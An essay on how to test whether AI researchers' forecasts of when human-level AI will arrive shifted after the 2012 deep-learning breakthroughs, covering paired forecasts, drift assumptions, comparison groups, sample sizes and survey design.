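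Statements that give only an earliest or latest date can still be useful. Someone who said "not before 2050" in 2011 and "certainly by 2040" in 2015 must have become more optimistic, even though neither statement gives a median. But "certainly by 2050" followed by "not before 2030" would not show whether the person had become more optimistic or more pessimistic.

Both statements also have to be about the same kind of AI. For example, how Legg's opinion changed depends on whether his old target was closer to minimal or to full AGI. But some pairs with different definitions would still be usable. *Forecasting AI Progress* points out that if people give an earlier date for a harder milestone than they once gave for an easier one, they must have changed their minds.

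The main result should also exclude pairs that mix the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years question formats. In the 2019 survey, the fixed-probabilities format produced waits about 43% shorter than the fixed-years format, a difference about twice the size of a change worth looking for. (The paper gives the difference as 57%, apparently another logarithm read as a percentage.)

### Five invented people

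The remaining steps are to subtract drift and account for people whose second forecast is missing. The table applies these steps to five invented people. Each gave a median date in 2011, and the searchers found a second one from 2015 for everyone but Elif. The last two columns compare the wait in 2015 with the wait expected if only time had passed. The first of these columns assumes a constant yearly chance, which leaves the wait unchanged. The second assumes no drift, which shortens the wait by four years.

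| Person | Date in 2011 | Date in 2015 | Years remaining | Change if the chance was constant | Change if there was no drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2041 | 2039 | 30, then 24 | 20% shorter | 8% shorter |
| Ben | 2051 | 2055 | 40, then 40 | None | 11% longer |
| Chloe | 2031 | 2031 | 20, then 16 | 20% shorter | None |
| David | 2061 | 2075 | 50, then 60 | 20% longer | 30% longer |
| Elif | 2071 | Not found | 60, then unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

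Whether the four people with known dates became slightly more optimistic or slightly more pessimistic depends on what we assume they believed in 2011. Their dates moved four years later on average, but averaging d and converting back gives a wait 6% shorter if the yearly chance was constant and 8% longer if there was no drift. Their 10% and 90% dates, which Kruel asked for, would help to choose between these assumptions. Where nobody recorded those dates, analysts should report both results.

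Elif might have stopped making predictions because she lost interest in the subject or joined a company that disliked them. The analysts can't know why she stopped, but they can calculate how much her missing prediction could change the average. If her wait at most halved or doubled after allowing for drift, then with a constant yearly chance, the average for all five would be between 17% shorter and 9% longer.

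On a real list, missing people would be the biggest problem. Suppose the average forecast wait had become 20% shorter among the people with two statements, and assume it had at most doubled among the others. The searchers could then be certain that the whole list had become more optimistic only if they had found second statements for more than about 76% of it. If the missing people's average wait had grown by at most 20%, about 45% would be enough. Both levels would be hard to reach because few AI researchers repeat their forecasts in public.

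### A comparison group

Even a clear change in forecasts wouldn't show that AlexNet caused it, because other things could have affected them too. IBM's Watson won *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, books and films about AI came out, and people grew older. A comparison group can remove influences that affected everyone equally. Deep learning took over vision and speech by 2014 but some other fields later, so researchers in those later fields could serve as the comparison group.

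Language processing could serve as a comparison field, since *Forecasting AI Progress* dates much of that field's recent progress to 2018 and later, but automated planning or theorem proving might be cleaner because neural networks were already doing well in machine translation by 2014. Analysts should sort people by what they published in 2011, because sorting by later publications would misplace a planning researcher who switched to deep learning because of AlexNet.

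The calculation is called difference-in-differences. It subtracts one group's average change from the other's:

effect = (average d in vision and speech) − (average d in the comparison fields)

Suppose, in an invented example with a constant yearly chance, that the typical predicted wait fell from 40 years to 30 among people in vision and speech, and from 50 to 45 among people in planning. The first group's wait is 75% of what it was and the second's is 90%. Dividing 0.75 by 0.90 gives 0.83, so working in vision or speech shortened the predicted wait by about 17%. This holds only if both groups' waits would have changed by the same proportion without the breakthroughs. Analysts could check that assumption if enough people in each group had made two forecasts before 2012.

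Planning researchers also read about AlexNet, and some may have changed their forecast dates because of it. If that made waits 25% shorter in both groups, the calculation would give an effect of zero even though AlexNet had changed forecasts across the whole field. The calculation can measure only the extra effect of seeing deep learning up close.

The difference between the groups could even have the wrong sign, because some speech researchers already expected deep networks to succeed and so had less to learn from AlexNet than a planning researcher who had dismissed neural networks years before. A comparison group can help check what caused a change in forecasts, but the simple average change better shows whether forecasts moved.

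### How many people it would take

The number of pairs needed depends on how much individuals' changes differ. If s is the standard deviation of d and δ is the average change to detect, the number is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it would detect a real change of size δ four times out of five.

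If s is 0.8, about two-thirds of people would end up with a wait between 55% shorter and 2.2 times as long. This value is an assumption, since nobody has measured s for these years. A 20% shortening makes δ equal to 0.223, and the formula then gives about 100 people.

| People with two forecasts | Smallest average shortening the test would probably detect |
|---|---|
| 20 | 39% |
| 49 | 27% |
| 100 | 20% |
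| 450 | 10% |

The row for 20 people is roughly the sample Kruel's interviews could have provided if everyone who gave him a full set of dates had made a second forecast. The row for 49 matches the size of the panel surveyed in 2016 and 2019. *Forecasting AI Progress* attributes the difficulty of detecting changes to the small panel and recommends larger samples over more than three years.

The test would need about 40 people if s were 0.5 and nearly 230 if it were 1.2. The repeat predictions that AI Impacts deleted might give a first estimate of s, though people who publish several predictions may change their minds unusually often.

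Difference-in-differences needs a much larger sample, because both groups' averages are uncertain. Detecting a 20% effect would take about 200 people in each group, and it seems very unlikely that 400 AI researchers published dated forecasts both before and after 2012.

Remembered forecasts look even worse by the same arithmetic. A 20% shortening is about 0.28 standard deviations when s is 0.8, which is smaller than the average hindsight effect in either of the two reviews. This is only a rough comparison because those reviews cover very different questions, but the bias could easily be as large as the change the test is meant to detect. A larger sample wouldn't help, because it would reduce random error but not a shared bias.

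### What would count as an answer

Before the search, the analysts should write down which results would settle the question. *Forecasting AI Progress* is a good model because its team posted an analysis plan in advance. When they later preferred a different way of combining forecasts, they said so and also reported the results of the planned method.

A reasonable rule would be to conclude that people became more optimistic if, under both drift assumptions, the whole 95% margin of error around the average d is below zero, and more pessimistic if it is all above zero. Either result should also hold after a plausible allowance for the missing people.

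The analysts need a separate rule for concluding that forecasts didn't change, because a small study can miss a large change. They might decide that an average wait anywhere from 20% shorter to 25% longer is too small a change to matter (the two limits are equally far from zero on the logarithmic scale). They could then report no important change only if the whole margin of error fell between those limits. With 100 people, it would do so if the average wait was between about 6% shorter and 7% longer. With 49 people, as in the 2016–2019 panel, the margin would be slightly too wide even if the average change was exactly zero, so that panel could not have shown that opinion was stable by this standard.

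Any other result would leave the question open. This is the most likely outcome because there are too few paired statements. The analysts should still publish the individual changes, because an average near zero could mean that nobody changed their forecast, or that AlexNet made half the field more optimistic and half more pessimistic.

Even a decisive result would apply only to people who wrote down a predicted date both before and after the breakthroughs. It would leave out researchers who never made a forecast and everyone who joined the field after 2012.

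### What surveys can do now

Future surveys can test the claim more directly by asking the same people again. Pollsters were already doing this in 2012, the year of AlexNet. *Methodology of the RAND Continuous 2012 Presidential Election Poll* (Kapteyn, Meijer and Weerman, 2014) describes a poll that repeatedly asked the same Americans for the percent chance that they would vote for each candidate. The survey of company finance chiefs run by the Richmond Fed and its partners has since switched from drawing a new sample each time to using a panel.

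Sarma and colleagues leave open whether forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys moved to earlier dates in response to real progress or because of an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The habit can't explain the whole move, since it would have kept the predicted wait for AGI constant. Sarma and colleagues hope that panels like LEAP can separate real changes of mind from noise.

The wording of the question should stay fixed too, even if it proves unclear. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained whether "most human professions" meant most kinds of profession or the ones in which most people work. Correcting the question would make it clearer, but the answers could no longer be compared with those from 2013. A new survey should therefore give the old wording to a random half of the respondents and the new wording to the other half, which would also show how much the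 wording affects the answers.

Panel members age, though, and may repeat an old answer just to seem consistent. Each round should therefore also put the same question to a fresh sample. The 2019 survey included a fresh sample but gave it a different definition of HLMI, so the comparison with the panel is hard to interpret.

Surveys should also run on a fixed schedule, as LEAP's monthly rounds do, because nobody knows when the next breakthrough will come. They could usefully ask people beforehand how likely they think particular results are if human-level AI is near, and if it is far off. Researchers could then judge the size of a change in forecasts as well as its direction. According to Collins, Tetlock calculated that when events surprised them, his more flexible experts changed their views about 59% as much as they should have, and the more dogmatic ones only 19%.

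Finally, survey teams should publish each person's matched answers under a code number instead of a name, so that others can follow individuals without identifying them. The Forecasting Research Institute already reports how many of its panelists moved up or down, but outsiders need the matched answers to test other assumptions about drift or leave out extreme cases.

The most urgent step is to resurvey the 1,580 researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey in December 2024. They gave their forecasts before AI began solving famous mathematical problems in 2026. If AI Impacts can still match them to their old answers, it could ask them the same questions this winter, while the change is recent and nobody has to rely on memory.
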